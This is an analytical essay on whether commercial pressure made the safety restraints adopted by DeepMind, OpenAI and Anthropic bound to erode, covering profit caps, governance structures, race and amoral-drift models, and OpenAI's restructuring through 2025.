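# Commercial incentives and the restraint of the early AI safety organisations: was its erosion inevitable?

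## The organisations, what they promised and what the claim says

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading developers of artificial intelligence, were founded by people who believed that AI as capable as humans, known as artificial general intelligence or AGI, could do enormous harm, and that ordinary commercial motives were a poor guide to building it. Each organisation therefore accepted some limits, such as capping what investors could earn or promising to hold back in certain circumstances. Many of those limits loosened after the technology became very valuable. By November 2026 Anthropic was a public company worth about $1 trillion, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described it as losing allies who had helped make it. Some writers think this loosening was inevitable, but whether they are right depends a good deal on exactly what they are claiming.

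### Who founded them, and why they built AI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. An interviewer at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described their ambition to Hassabis as solving intelligence and then solving everything else. In a 2011 interview that NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* calls revealing, Legg ranked AI first among the century's risks, just ahead of an engineered pathogen, and guessed that the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI might be 5% or might be 50%. His reason for building it anyway was that nobody could make a thing safe before understanding what it was, and that abstract analysis would stay shaky until researchers had something concrete to study. That reasoning supports building AI, but not obviously inside a company. Legg also worried that if companies and governments recognised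 the danger late, they might panic in secret and start an arms race.

OpenAI opened in December 2015 with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. In an email to Musk that year, quoted by the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory willing to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Donors pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI stated more bluntly that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", so it had to work at the cutting edge.

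Dario and Daniela Amodei and five others founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of the founding team had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI to behave well reliably, and that rapid progress may set off races in which companies or nations deploy systems they cannot trust. The company justifies building large models by arguing that a laboratory far behind the leaders cannot study what matters, because the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety techniques work only on large models. Anthropic conceded that this was an awkward position, since research done for safety's sake could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

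On balance, the founders' fear looks sincere, so the interesting question is what happened to them later. If their warnings had always been marketing, as a cynic would say, there would never have been any restraint to lose. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. Altman's email fits that description, although it was also a pitch to a rich donor.

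### What a model costs, and who can own a company

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Training one is expensive because, for more than a decade, the most dependable way to get a better model has been to use more computation, which requires more specialised chips, larger data centres and more electricity. Anthropic's founders helped to measure this relation in 2019, and researchers call the resulting formulas scaling laws. By Anthropic's account, the computation used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year. Costs rose as well. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its share sale included $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases. That is more than 400 times OpenAI's founding pledge.

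How an organisation can raise such sums depends on its legal form. A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn money but has to spend it on its purpose, and its donors get nothing back. A company can sell equity, a share in its ownership and future profits. It can also pay its staff in equity, which can make them rich if the company succeeds. In an initial public offering, a company sells shares to the general public for the first time. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares in its offering at $83 each, so buyers paid about $93.5 billion.

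Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before a public offering, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors must also weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. To show how an ordinary corporation differs, the law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders if they had refused Elon Musk's 2022 offer, which was far more than the company was worth, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. A public benefit charter is meant to free directors from that constraint. But the experts consulted by Ortutay (2026)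 for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said that Anthropic would have wide leeway in deciding how to measure its own benefit to society.

### Four kinds of restraint

A restraint is any limit an organisation sets on its own profit, speed, releases or permitted uses, or on its investors' control, for the sake of safety or the public. A mission statement alone does not qualify. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the three companies' statements, and all of them still profess to benefit humanity. Edits to such a statement do not always matter either. Anthropic's first corporate purpose, in 2021, was AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that later versions have "long term benefit" instead, but neither wording clearly binds the company more tightly than the other.

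The restraints that did bind, or that the founders meant to bind, fall into four kinds. Each has an early example:

- Limits on profit: OpenAI promised in 2015 to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".
- Control by people who are not investors: DeepMind's owners sold it to Google in 2014 on condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its work on AGI.
- Promises to stop or slow: OpenAI undertook in 2018 to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.
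- Refusals to release a model or permit a use: OpenAI promised, also in 2018, to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power".

OpenAI soon limited profit in a second way, by setting up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). Under the cap, which lasted until 2025, the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the cap as partly a way to share the gains and partly a way to remove the incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous, which a company has if it can capture value without limit.

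Control by non-investors depends on mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who can put the mission above profit. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

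These restraints start to cost money at different times, which affects what their survival can prove. A profit limit puts investors off from the first day. Holding back a finished model loses revenue at once, as when Anthropic kept the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research. OpenAI's promise to step aside cost nothing for years, because its typical trigger was a rival with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the promise out of its new principles in 2026 (Euronews, 2026), but even if the promise had survived, eight years without a test would have been weak evidence of resolve. A board of guardians that has never had to say no is weak evidence for the same reason.

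### Two claims and their tests

People who say commercial incentives were always going to erode restraint may be making either of two claims. The inevitability claim is that restraint was bound to give way as AI grew more valuable, whatever the founders intended. The tendency claim is that commercial pressure makes the loss of restraint likely but not certain.

Few writers make the inevitability claim without a hedge. Dominik Hermle's *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, an essay published in July 2024 and also released as a recording by The Nonlinear Library (2024), comes closest. It says of the companies' internal rules, corporate structures and policy work that "strong profitability incentives increasingly force these efforts into ineffectiveness". On this view, only companies that maximise profit can afford to stay at the frontier, so a cautious laboratory has to behave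 like the rest. *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote for Interconnects that autumn, makes nearly the same claim. Lambert thought Anthropic's culture was still more attentive to safety than OpenAI's, but he expected the same conflict there and wrote that this "seems inevitable". *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) stops just short of the full claim, reporting industry insiders' view that the race for AI supremacy "may be impossible to reconcile" with the push for safety.

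Tallarita makes the tendency claim, arguing that no contract can settle in advance how a board should balance safety and business. The board therefore keeps its discretion, and the outcome depends on who sits on it and what pressure they face. Tallarita calls making a safety commitment stick "a very difficult challenge, perhaps insoluble even", yet asks for bold experiments in giving outsiders the power and the motive to enforce it, which would be pointless if failure were certain. Andy Matuschak makes a similar argument in *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the company's 2023 essay. Matuschak argued that everyone involved, from funders to employees, would face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic had not discussed them. Matuschak concluded that a promise to resist needed a long justification, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody could resist.

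One lasting counterexample under real pressure refutes the inevitability claim. "Real pressure" has to mean that the organisation stood to lose serious money or ground against rivals by keeping the restraint, and that somebody with influence wanted it gone. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made much the same point about Anthropic when she told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". "Lasting" is harder to define. A believer can always answer that the restraint has not fallen yet, and Lambert's expectation about Anthropic allows that answer because it has no date. But a claim that no amount of survival could count against has little value. A fair standard is that the restraint outlasts the pressure and that the organisation does not quietly drop it once attention has moved on.

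If a laboratory kept its restraints, could not raise money and fell behind the frontier, the inevitability claim as stated would be false, because the laboratory's restraint would not have given way. But Hermle would still be right that only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier, and the laboratory's good conduct would not have made the public safer. A counterexample to both claims has to come from an organisation that is still at the frontier. Older industries can provide evidence about whether commercial pressure always erodes restraint, but a restrained brewery or drug company cannot settle what is possible in frontier AI, which has unusual costs.

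The same counterexample would not refute the tendency claim, since "likely" allows exceptions. That claim would be weakened if restraints survived about as often as they failed when much money was at stake, or failed just as often when little was. With three organisations and perhaps a dozen restraints between them, nobody can measure these rates precisely. A run of failures can't establish inevitability either. If every restraint had a 90% chance of failing, and the cases were independent, ten out of ten would still fail about 35% of the time. Even if every restraint failed, the record would therefore be consistent with the weaker claim, and the stronger one would also need an argument about the mechanism that made failure inevitable.

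### Changing one's mind and giving in

Sometimes an organisation drops a restraint because the people who set it have learned that it was a mistake. Such a case supports neither claim, though to outsiders it can look the same as giving in to commercial pressure.

OpenAI's change of 2019 shows how hard it can be to separate the influence of evidence from the need for money. OpenAI said it had decided to grow much faster than planned because it had discovered that the most dramatic systems used the most computing power. The discovery was real, but acting on it took billions of dollars, and OpenAI said in the same announcement that it wanted to raise more capital and offer staff the kind of equity that start-ups offer. Evidence changed the research plan, and the need for money then changed the legal form. OpenAI had allowed for such a change, writing that it might update its structure as the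 world changed while its commitment to the mission would stay fixed.

Advance notice is some help in distinguishing changes driven by evidence from changes driven by money. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. Later secrecy therefore did not in itself break a promise, although secrecy also protects a lead over competitors. The direction of the revisions also helps. An organisation that follows the evidence should sometimes tighten a rule at its own expense, and if it interprets every new finding in a way that favours revenue, it is probably not basing its decisions on the findings. Nobody can test whether the same people, with the same evidence and no money at stake, would have decided the same way. The closest substitute is the judgement of people who saw the evidence and had nothing to gain, which is one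 reason to pay attention to what mission guardians and departing safety staff say.

Some cases will still be ambiguous. Anthropic explained in 2023 that it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. This is a sensible judgement about risk, since a model that adds little to what people can already use adds little danger. But the gap had narrowed because competitors had released stronger models, and a company that always reasons this way will let its least cautious rival decide when it releases its own.

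## Why money and competition would be expected to overcome good intentions

Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have described four mechanisms that might have made the failure of restraint inevitable, even though the founders saw the danger coming and had planned for it. One works through shareholders, one through staff and suppliers, one through rivals, and one through the decline of organisations that hold back. None requires the founders to have been greedy or insincere, but each depends on at least one doubtful assumption.

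### Shareholders who would vote no but sell anyway

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) calls the process by which market pressure makes companies shed social commitments "amoral drift". In its model, a founder has sold a company to many small shareholders, and the board must choose between a "clean" policy and a "dirty" one. The dirty policy earns more, but the harm it does to outsiders exceeds the extra profit. The board intends to stay clean. Then a bidder who cares only about money, and plans to switch to the dirty policy, offers to buy everyone's shares for more than they are worth under the clean one. The bidder adds that shareholders who hold out will get a lower price once the takeover has succeeded.

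Small shareholders do best to sell whether they expect the bid to fail or succeed. If it fails, they will have sold at the high price and can buy back at the old one, and if it succeeds, holding out would have paid less. They have little reason to consider the harm, since one small holding will almost certainly not decide the outcome. So they sell even if they would have voted against the bid.

Suppose the company has 100 million shares, the bid is $10 above the market price, shareholders who don't sell will get little more than the old price, and the dirty policy will do $3 billion of harm. A holder of 100 shares gains about $1,000 by selling. This holder counts a dollar of harm to others as ten cents of personal loss and has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds.

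How this person would vote depends on how much of the harm a small owner feels responsible for, which Hart and Zingales have modelled in two ways. In 2017 they assumed that people feel responsible in proportion to their stake. This holder's millionth of the $3 billion harm is $3,000, which at a weight of 0.1 feels like a loss of $300, so this holder would also vote for the bid. The holder would vote against it only if the weight were above one third, because the gain is $10 per share and the harm is $30.

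*The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) applies the weight to the whole effect on other people. Here that effect is $3 billion of harm minus the about $1 billion that the other shareholders gain, which leaves $2 billion, and a tenth of that is $200 million. A voter in the model reasons as if their vote will decide the outcome, so the shareholder compares $200 million with $1,000 and votes no. When deciding whether to sell, the same shareholder multiplies the $200 million by one in a million, gets $200, and takes the $1,000.

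| Version of the model | Weight on harm | Gain from the bid | Harm felt when voting | Harm felt when selling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.1 | $1,000 | $300 | under one cent | votes for the bid, sells |
| 2017 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $1,500 | under one cent | votes against it, sells |
| 2022 | 0.1 | $1,000 | $200 million | $200 | votes against it, sells |

The 2022 assumption makes the conflict between voting and selling much sharper, but it also makes the sale less certain. Under it, a holder with a weight above 0.5 would refuse to sell even at one-in-a-million odds, which nobody would do under the 2017 assumption.

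Hart and Zingales argue that rich idealists won't reverse this process by buying dirty companies and cleaning them up. If a company makes $150 while doing $60 of harm, and could make $100 while doing none, an idealist would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth $100 once cleaned up. An existing shareholder might well vote for the change, but few people will pay to take responsibility for harm they did not cause, so companies drift only towards the dirty policy.

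The argument is weakest at the takeover bid, as Hart and Zingales pointed out. Court decisions in Delaware, the state whose law governs many American companies, have made it hard for a bidder to threaten that shareholders who refuse to sell will get a much lower price. Boards can also adopt defences known as poison pills, which in practice force a bidder to win a shareholder vote, where shareholders who dislike the harm can object. In 2021, 81% of the shareholders of DuPont, a chemical company, backed a proposal that it disclose its plastic pollution. But disclosure costs little, so the vote is weak evidence of how much they would have given up to reduce the pollution.

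Hart and Zingales thought some drift would persist because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise financial value. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, said in 2016, "We only have one responsibility as investors: to maximize return." This belief is powerful, but people can change it, and public benefit charters are one attempt to do so. Hart and Zingales doubted that these charters would achieve much, because courts rarely second-guess a board and it would be very hard to sue one for neglecting its mission.

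The drift also depends on shareholders feeling responsible only for what their own decisions cause. A shareholder who asked what would happen if everybody sold would refuse a bid like the one above at any weight over one third. Hart and Zingales reasonably set this possibility aside, because people who always thought this way would also never shirk at work or sell an overpriced car.

### Staff and suppliers with a stake in the profits

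OpenAI and Anthropic grew without dispersed public shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that both companies prepared for pressure from shareholders but left themselves open to pressure from more powerful "superstakeholders". These are employees or suppliers whom the company cannot do without and who also hold a large stake in its future profits.

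Superstakeholders exist because start-ups are short of cash. A young AI company can't pay the full price of the scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing it needs, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays employees and suppliers partly in equity. An employee on a plain salary, or a supplier waiting for an invoice to clear, prefers a steady company, but someone who owns part of the company has more reason to favour a gamble because they share in the winnings if it succeeds. In most industries the fear of losing their jobs would make employees more cautious, but skilled AI developers can easily find new ones.

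Equity also affects these people differently from ordinary investors, because they can do more than complain. Essential staff can walk out together, and a cloud company can switch off the servers. Altman once told an interviewer that Microsoft would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work if it did that. The sums are also large. In early 2024 OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter interprets the staff revolt that returned Altman to office in November 2023 as superstakeholders defending their money, though it concedes this is speculation.

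That concession points to the argument's weakest step, from having a financial motive to acting on it. Employees who defend a chief executive may be protecting their shares, but they may also trust the person or think the board has blundered. Their power to cripple a company by leaving can also protect restraint. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, observed in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that employees of technology companies had already shown how much they cared about the social effects of their work. Researchers who joined a laboratory for its safety mission could threaten to leave if it dropped the mission, and the company would have just as much trouble replacing them.

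The chapter also considers whether companies could change people's financial incentives. A company could give staff more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if its systems caused accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and share awards usually pay out after about three years, while the worst risks may take much longer to appear. A company could instead raise cash by selling debt that turns into equity if it abandons its mission, which would dilute the holdings of everybody who had pushed for the change. Such debt needs buyers willing to accept a low return, and there may not be enough of them to fund a frontier laboratory. The chapter concludes only that drift "may still be inevitable".

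### A race in which caution costs speed

A takeover bidder or a restless workforce could undo a company's restraint even if it had no competitors. Rivals add a separate problem, and the best-known model of it is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's ability to build it is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

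The teams' behaviour also depends on enmity, *e*, and maximum ability, *μ*. A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − *e* to its rivals, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Maximum ability determines how much of a gap in ability a team can make up by dropping precautions. When *μ* is 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap. When *μ* is 5, it can make up only a fifth of that gap.

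Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. If no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, the probability of disaster is:

risk = 1 − *μ*/(*en*) when *μ* is less than *en*, and 0 otherwise.

To derive the formula, suppose every team has the same safety level *s*, and one of them trims its precautions slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the amount trimmed divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases trimming only adds danger. Trimming stops benefiting the team when *se*/*μ* equals 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

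Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the risks of disaster that the formulas give for some sample values:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum ability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own ability | Teams know everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
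| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, and reducing enmity always lowers it. Information increases the danger, because teams that know their position can see when a risk is worth taking. In the last two rows, however, five teams are less dangerous than two. When teams know only their own ability, only the weak ones take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

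This model does not include money. A nonprofit that badly wanted to beat its rivals would cut corners just as a company would, and its reasons might be high-minded, such as distrust of what its rivals would do with the technology. Profit can raise enmity, because losing a commercial race means losing revenue, but pride, patriotism or fear can raise it too. If the laboratories behaved as the model predicts, commercial incentives would explain only part of their behaviour.

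The model also does not make carelessness inevitable. Whenever *μ* is at least as large as *en* and the teams know nothing, every team chooses complete safety. The model produces bad outcomes only for some parameter values, and nobody has measured these parameters for real laboratories. Its most questionable assumption is that the race has a single finish line and whoever crosses it first gets nearly everything. Askell and colleagues thought AI development might instead be a race without an end, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. They also pointed out that late entrants to a market often do better than the pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. A smaller prize for being first would give companies less reason to skimp on safety.

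### When cooperation is rational

In the race model each team takes its rivals' safety levels as given. Real companies can talk, watch one another and retaliate. Askell and colleagues asked when it makes sense for a company to develop AI responsibly in the hope that a competitor will do the same. Their answer compares four results for the company: *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. If the company thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will be careful, it should be careful itself when

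*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose that *a* is 4, *b* is 0, *c* is 5 and *d* is 1. The company then gains by being careless whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust will help. But if a lawsuit or a fine reduces the reward for being careless alone from 5 to 3, caution becomes the better choice whenever *p* is above one half, even though the company's motives haven't changed. Askell and colleagues list five things that make caution more likely: more trust, a bigger gain from shared caution, a smaller loss from being cautious alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cautious rival, and a worse result when everyone is careless.

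Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives each a reason to build a reputation for keeping its word. OpenAI's promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival fits this analysis, because it gave a cautious rival reason to expect that caution would not mean losing everything. But such arrangements work only if each side can see whether the other is complying, which is difficult when neither can easily tell how safe a model is.

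### Whether customers pay for safety

Restraint would last much longer if it made money. Askell and colleagues apply to AI the standard economic argument that customers who can recognise a dangerous product will avoid it or pay less for it, so a company that expects to deal with the same customers for years has good commercial reasons to be careful. Fear of lawsuits and regulation has the same effect. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety, probably because regulation and liability make them bear more of the cost of a dangerous drug.

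This argument works well for restraints that protect the buyer. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its clients' data, so a laboratory that prevents leaks well may earn more. The argument is much weaker for the dangers that worried the founders, because customers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. A large enough catastrophe would also cost more than the company is worth, and the company has little financial reason to prepare for losses it could not pay.

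Customers also seem to have little reason to pay extra because a supplier has capped its investors' returns or let trustees choose its board. Markets may well reward reliable products without rewarding profit limits or independent control. Askell and colleagues gave no measurements of what AI customers pay for safety, so their paper shows how the incentive could work but not how strong it is.

### How careful organisations lose ground

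The frontier could become less restrained even if no laboratory weakened its own restraints. Suppose two laboratories start level, and one doubles its resources every year while the other grows by only 80% a year because of its precautions. After five years the careful laboratory has 37% of their combined resources, and after ten it has 26%. Its staff may be just as principled as before, but it trains fewer of the strongest models and has less influence on industry practice. This selection effect is the mechanism behind Hermle's claim that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier.

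Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has applied this kind of reasoning to the whole history of technology. His early academic work concerned technological determinism, a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society whatever people intend. Critics had replied that technology only opens doors and people choose whether to walk through them. Dafoe answered in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that "military economic competition" "forces us through". A group can ignore a useful invention for a while, but if another group adopts it and gains an advantage, the first must eventually follow or lose its resources. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion by other countries.

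Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa rulers, who gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns until people had largely lost the skill. The policy lasted about 200 years. Then in 1853 Commodore Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised. Dafoe concludes that Japan could refuse the technology only as long as stronger countries left it alone. But Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that Japan was able to hold out for so long because it was an island and hard to invade. An organisation that holds back loses out quickly only if its rivals are close and nothing protects it from them.

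Organisations can also change in response to competition before they lose to rivals. Dafoe borrows the idea of vicarious selection from a historian of aviation. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aeroplanes, and a company's leaders can similarly imagine being overtaken and loosen a rule in advance. The prospect of careful organisations losing out can therefore erode restraint inside them. Leaders who overestimate the danger of falling behind will give up restraints that they could have kept without being overtaken.

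The selection argument's most questionable premise is that restraint slows growth enough to matter. If precautions had lowered the careful laboratory's growth from 100% a year only to 98%, it would still have had about 47% of the combined resources after ten years. Hart and Zingales add that competition can reduce how much owners lose by refusing to run a dirty company. When a crowded market has pushed prices below the cost of clean production, owners give up less by closing a clean company than they would have given up by staying clean when profits were high. But closing it leaves the market to the dirty companies.

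Hart and Zingales raise a harder question about a market with only two companies. If the clean company will lose its customers to a dirty rival, its owners may think it better to stay in business and do somewhat less harm than the rival would have done. Hart and Zingales leave open whether that is acceptable. The same question applies to Anthropic's explanation for releasing Claude, that the gap with other public models had narrowed.

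### What would turn the tendency into a necessity

Together, these arguments make a strong case that restraint will come under pressure. To conclude that it must erode, one also has to make three doubtful assumptions: that restraint is always expensive, that no organisation can absorb any of the expense, and that nothing outside the competition can change its rewards.

Some restraints hurt a company commercially more than others, as the contrast between OpenAI's profit cap and its promise to step aside showed. If commercial pressure causes the erosion, we would expect a company to drop a restraint sooner the more it hurts the business.

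Organisations also differ in how much room they have for caution. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that the further a leader is ahead of its nearest rival, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. A company with a rich owner or a profitable business elsewhere also has some room for caution. These advantages may not last, but the people who hold them can use them while they do. Dafoe, whose theory gives competition such a large role, told 80,000 Hours that at pivotal moments much depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals. Dafoe was explaining a decision to join DeepMind and advise its leaders, and so had a personal reason to believe this, but the claim is at least consistent with the theory. Individuals tend to matter in close studies of particular decisions but not in studies of whole centuries. Both findings can be right, because one laboratory's conduct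 over ten years is a different subject from an industry's direction over a hundred.

Outside enforcement could change the outcome most, because it can bind careless companies as well as careful ones. The American nuclear industry inspects its own plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the chemical industry has a similar voluntary programme called Responsible Care. Researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, and Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator backs it with real penalties. A comparable arrangement for AI would be harder to build, because a company could respond to national rules by moving abroad, but the claim of inevitability requires that it be impossible.

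Belief in inevitability can make cooperation fail. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that treating companies as driven purely by profit "can be self-fulfilling". In the inequality they use, a company's willingness to be careful depends on *p*, its estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful too. A company convinced that commercial pressure always wins will set *p* close to zero. With the numbers used earlier, a fine that made caution worthwhile for a trusting company would be too small to do so for this one. Its rival would see the resulting carelessness and lower its own estimate.

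## OpenAI: from a charity to a company preparing to sell shares, 2015–2026

OpenAI has rebuilt its legal structure twice, both times because its leaders wanted more money than the old structure could attract. In 2019 they put a company with capped profits under the nonprofit they had founded in 2015, and in 2025 they removed the cap. They had also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but dropped that plan after two state attorneys general intervened. Of OpenAI's two main structural restraints, only the nonprofit's control survived, at least on paper, though both were under much the same pressure.

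### A nonprofit that needed a big computer

OpenAI received only about an eighth of the $1 billion that donors pledged in 2015. Musk gave $38 million over several years, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its other donors had given more than $90 million.

OpenAI's need for money became urgent in August 2017, when one of its systems beat a top professional at Dota 2, a complicated multiplayer video game. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the founders' later court testimony about that moment. Altman recalled Musk saying straight after the win that they had to "figure out how to get way more capital". Sutskever explained that progress in AI needed a big computer, and The Ringer quotes him as calling the question of how to get one "the genesis of the for-profit conversations".

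The founders soon agreed that they needed a for-profit arm, but not on who would run it. Musk wanted control, and later tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla. The others refused, and Musk left the board in 2018.

No investor pushed the founders into this. OpenAI had no shareholders in 2017, and Brockman testified that Microsoft played no part in the for-profit talks or in the nonprofit board's 2018 decision to set up a company. Amoral drift works through shareholders, so it cannot explain the first change. The founders wanted to attract researchers, but they also worried about Google, then the leader in AI research. They changed their structure because they expected to lose, which is close to what Dafoe means by vicarious selection.

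OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, after these talks and before the company existed. The people who promised to stop competing with a safer project therefore already expected to need investors. Their promise covered only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", with no outside judge of which projects qualified, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter as a description of the principles its company would use. But the memorandum does not mention the promise to stop competing or give anyone an obvious way to enforce it.

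### The profit cap in numbers

The cap of 100 times the investment in OpenAI's 2019 company applied only to the first round, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples later. Investors and employees also had to accept that the Charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. For someone who invested $10 million in the first round, the cap would have worked like this:

| Earnings without a cap | The investor keeps | The nonprofit receives |
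|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

In 2019 the cap was a small concession, because it took nothing from investors until their investment had grown a hundredfold, and most investors in young companies would be delighted with a tenfold return. It became a larger one as OpenAI grew. The Ringer reports that an early $20 million investment by the University of Michigan's endowment was worth $2 billion by May 2026. If the endowment had invested on the first round's terms and the cap had still existed, the investment would just have reached the limit.

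Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, about a hundred times what the donors had given. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that most people at Microsoft had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims, and that much of the work Microsoft helped with was building giant data centres. These investments suggest that a laboratory can raise billions while capping its investors' returns. But Microsoft also got benefits that the cap did not limit, including rights to OpenAI's technology and a very large customer for its cloud business, so it may not have invested for the capped returns alone.

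### Dropping the cap and keeping control

In December 2024 OpenAI set out a plan to turn its company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have received shares and done charitable work, but it would no longer have overseen the business. OpenAI said it now needed so much capital that investors required conventional equity. A few months later SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, offered up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of 2025.

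Investors' demand for conventional equity explains the decision to drop the cap better than the reason Altman gave in May 2025. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did in a world with many strong AI companies. The argument has some merit, because only a company with enormous profits could reach the cap, and competition makes such profits less likely. But if competition made them that unlikely, the cap would have cost investors very little, and they would have had little reason to insist on its removal.

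The plan to end the nonprofit's control met more resistance. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began a review on 9 October 2024, when news of the plan first came out. The attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which for OpenAI means all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, supervises charitable assets held there and ran a parallel investigation. Campaigners also petitioned Bonta. In a May 2025 letter answering them, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying with the law, but that same month it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

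OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, once both attorneys general had agreed not to object. The limits on investors had by then gone through these stages:

| Date | Legal form | Limit on investors' returns | Who controls the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nonprofit | No investors | The nonprofit's board |
| 2019 | Company under the nonprofit | 100 times the investment for the first round | The nonprofit's board |
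| December 2024 (plan) | Public benefit corporation | None | The company's own board |
| October 2025 | Public benefit corporation | None | The nonprofit, through special shares |

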